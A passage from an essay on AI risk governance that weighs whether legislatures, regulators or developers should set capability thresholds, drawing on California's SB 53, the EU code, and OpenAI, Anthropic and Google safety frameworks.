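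The study doesn't show that the harm would be severe. Suppose a campaign used a model to hold 14-minute conversations with a million voters. The same conversations would take people about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for 130 of them. If the results carried over, the voters' average agreement would still be about two points higher months later, which might decide a close referendum but not most others. But the participants were paid, and most voters wouldn't spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. A threshold for manipulation would therefore have to cover how many people a model can reach as well as how persuasive it is.

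Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that if both sides of a debate rely on the same AI, its developer could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A developer that sets its own threshold for manipulation is therefore judging a danger it could cause. This makes the case for outside control stronger than it is for biological weapons, where developers gain nothing from the harm.

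### What the law caused

The order of events alone doesn't show that a law caused a change. For some changes, there is better evidence:

| Change | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic | California and EU law | Both companies say they wrote them to comply with legal requirements |
| OpenAI's limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion | California law | The wording is nearly the same, and OpenAI's voluntary limit is far higher |
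| Manipulation back on OpenAI's list | EU code | OpenAI had dropped it a year earlier, and SB 53 doesn't cover it |
| Manipulation in Anthropic's compliance framework | Probably the EU code | Anthropic left it out of its December 2025 description and included it by July 2026 |
| Google's threshold for manipulation | Unclear | Google added it two months after the code, but also chooses risks through its own research |
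| Thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattack | The companies | OpenAI's legal tiers repeat its earlier thresholds |
| Critical rating for Astra | OpenAI's voluntary policy | OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework |

Company practices also influenced the law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. But legislators chose the limits on harm. An earlier version of SB 53 set the number of casualties at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final law halved that number.

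No public evidence shows that either law has changed a decision to release a model. The nearest case may be from April 2026, when Anthropic and the European Commission discussed the company's models, including cybersecurity models that weren't yet available in the EU. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the code requires developers to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The Commission could therefore ask questions before a European launch, but nobody has reported that the answers changed Anthropic's plans.

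So far, the law has changed which harms companies write about more than the point at which they hold back a model.

### The case for setting thresholds in law

Setting a capability threshold requires deciding how much risk is tolerable, which is mostly a question of values, and working out which capability would create that much risk, which is mostly a technical question. Many arguments about who should set thresholds hold for only one of these judgments.

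Supporters of legal thresholds point out that the public bears most of the harm. An epidemic started with a model's help would kill people who had never used it, while the developer kept the revenue. The public also gets many of the benefits, so it doesn't follow that the law should be stricter than companies are. But a company shouldn't decide alone how much risk strangers have to accept. This argument doesn't show, however, that legislators are especially able to judge whether the danger begins with an eight-hour hacking task or a sixteen-hour one.

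The companies' own documents support a second premise, that rivals weaken each other's commitments. Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" for the change in its policy and says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. OpenAI's clause on rivals is further evidence. However, Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected the problem, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

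A law that binds every developer would remove much of this pressure, but a state or national law may not apply to rivals abroad. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom, but that would be much harder than passing a law in California.

Companies can also rewrite the limits they set themselves. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of those changes made a threshold harder to reach just as models approached it. But OpenAI kept its definition of Critical unchanged when Astra came close, and Google extended its requirements to less dangerous models. Legislators also revise their rules, and New York replaced most of the RAISE Act before it took effect. But legislators have to do this in public and win a vote, while a company needs only its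 own approval.

To make a threshold hard to weaken, a legislature would have to go further than the current laws, by writing the threshold into the statute or letting a regulator reject changes to it.

### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

Developers have evidence that nobody else has, such as test results from models without their usual refusals and records of customer use. But outsiders produced some of the best evidence on thresholds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion, and Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial with novices. Governments also know more than companies do about likely attackers.

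Developers can also share what they know. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that evaluators see unredacted reports and test the developer's most capable models. If that is practical, developers' private knowledge is a reason to give outsiders access, but it doesn't show that developers should have the final decision.

The argument that statutes age quickly is stronger. The EU's compute threshold already has this problem. If a legislature had written a particular biology test into law in 2024, nearly every leading model would now pass it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues for flexible minimum standards because safety practices are still at an early stage.

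Voluntary thresholds go out of date too, as OpenAI's unfinished rewrite of its Preparedness Framework shows. A limit on harm stays current because fifty deaths are as bad in 2030 as in 2025, even if the capability that could cause them changes every few months. A legislature could write the limit on harm into law and let an agency update the tests.

The last worry is that companies will do only what the law requires. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their voluntary policies and say these go beyond the law in places. But OpenAI's entry on manipulation names the risk, as the code requires, and says little more, which is what one would expect from a company aiming for the minimum. Even this is a small improvement, since OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The danger is greater for risks that companies already take seriously, where a weak rule could give them an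 excuse to do less. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave competition as the reason, and nothing suggests that the law caused the change.

### Three ways to divide the work

Most serious proposals divide the task. Under the present system, the law names the harms and developers set the thresholds. The EU code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois all work this way, though the states leave more to the developer. In 2025 Anthropic wanted a similar federal system, with published frameworks and no fixed technical methods. This approach adapts quickly and adds neglected harms to the list. But a developer can name a harm without defining a usable threshold for it, as OpenAI did with manipulation, and developers still decide how much risk the public should accept.

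A regulator could instead set or approve the limits. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have a regulator set the tolerable risk and companies set the capability thresholds, which gives each judgment to the party best suited to make it. But risk estimates are so uncertain that a company could meet almost any limit by choosing a convenient one. The regulator would therefore need enough experts to challenge the company's estimate. The EU's AI Office is building some of that capacity, but it doesn't approve developers' thresholds in advance and can only contest them.

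The shared capability limits that OpenAI has proposed could lead to a system like this, if someone other than the companies enforced them.

Third, independent evaluators could judge the developer's argument. Anthropic, the clearest supporter of this approach among the laboratories, says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. The Illinois audits don't go this far, because they only check whether a company followed its own framework.

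Anthropic's June proposal is much more demanding than any current US law. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. They would have to assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research. They would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage, and the evaluator would publish its own view of the risk. Fines would increase with global revenue.

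Anthropic also thinks there should eventually be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers several options. In one, a government agency could act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

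This is a substantial concession from a company that the law would bind, but it deserves some scepticism because the four risks are close to those Anthropic already prioritises. Manipulation is missing, although Anthropic now assesses it in its compliance framework. Companies would have 15 days to report incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. However, Anthropic also says Congress should override state laws only if it enacts rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal.

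The main weakness is that Anthropic doesn't define "significant risk". Evaluators who agree about the size of a risk may still disagree about whether it is significant, and a developer that can choose its evaluator will choose the most tolerant. Anthropic recognises this problem and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but the result would then depend partly on which evaluator a developer happened to get.

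If a legislature or agency decided how much risk to tolerate, the evaluators would agree on the limit. They would still disagree about whether a particular model met it, because the estimates are so uncertain, but none of them would be choosing the limit on the public's behalf.
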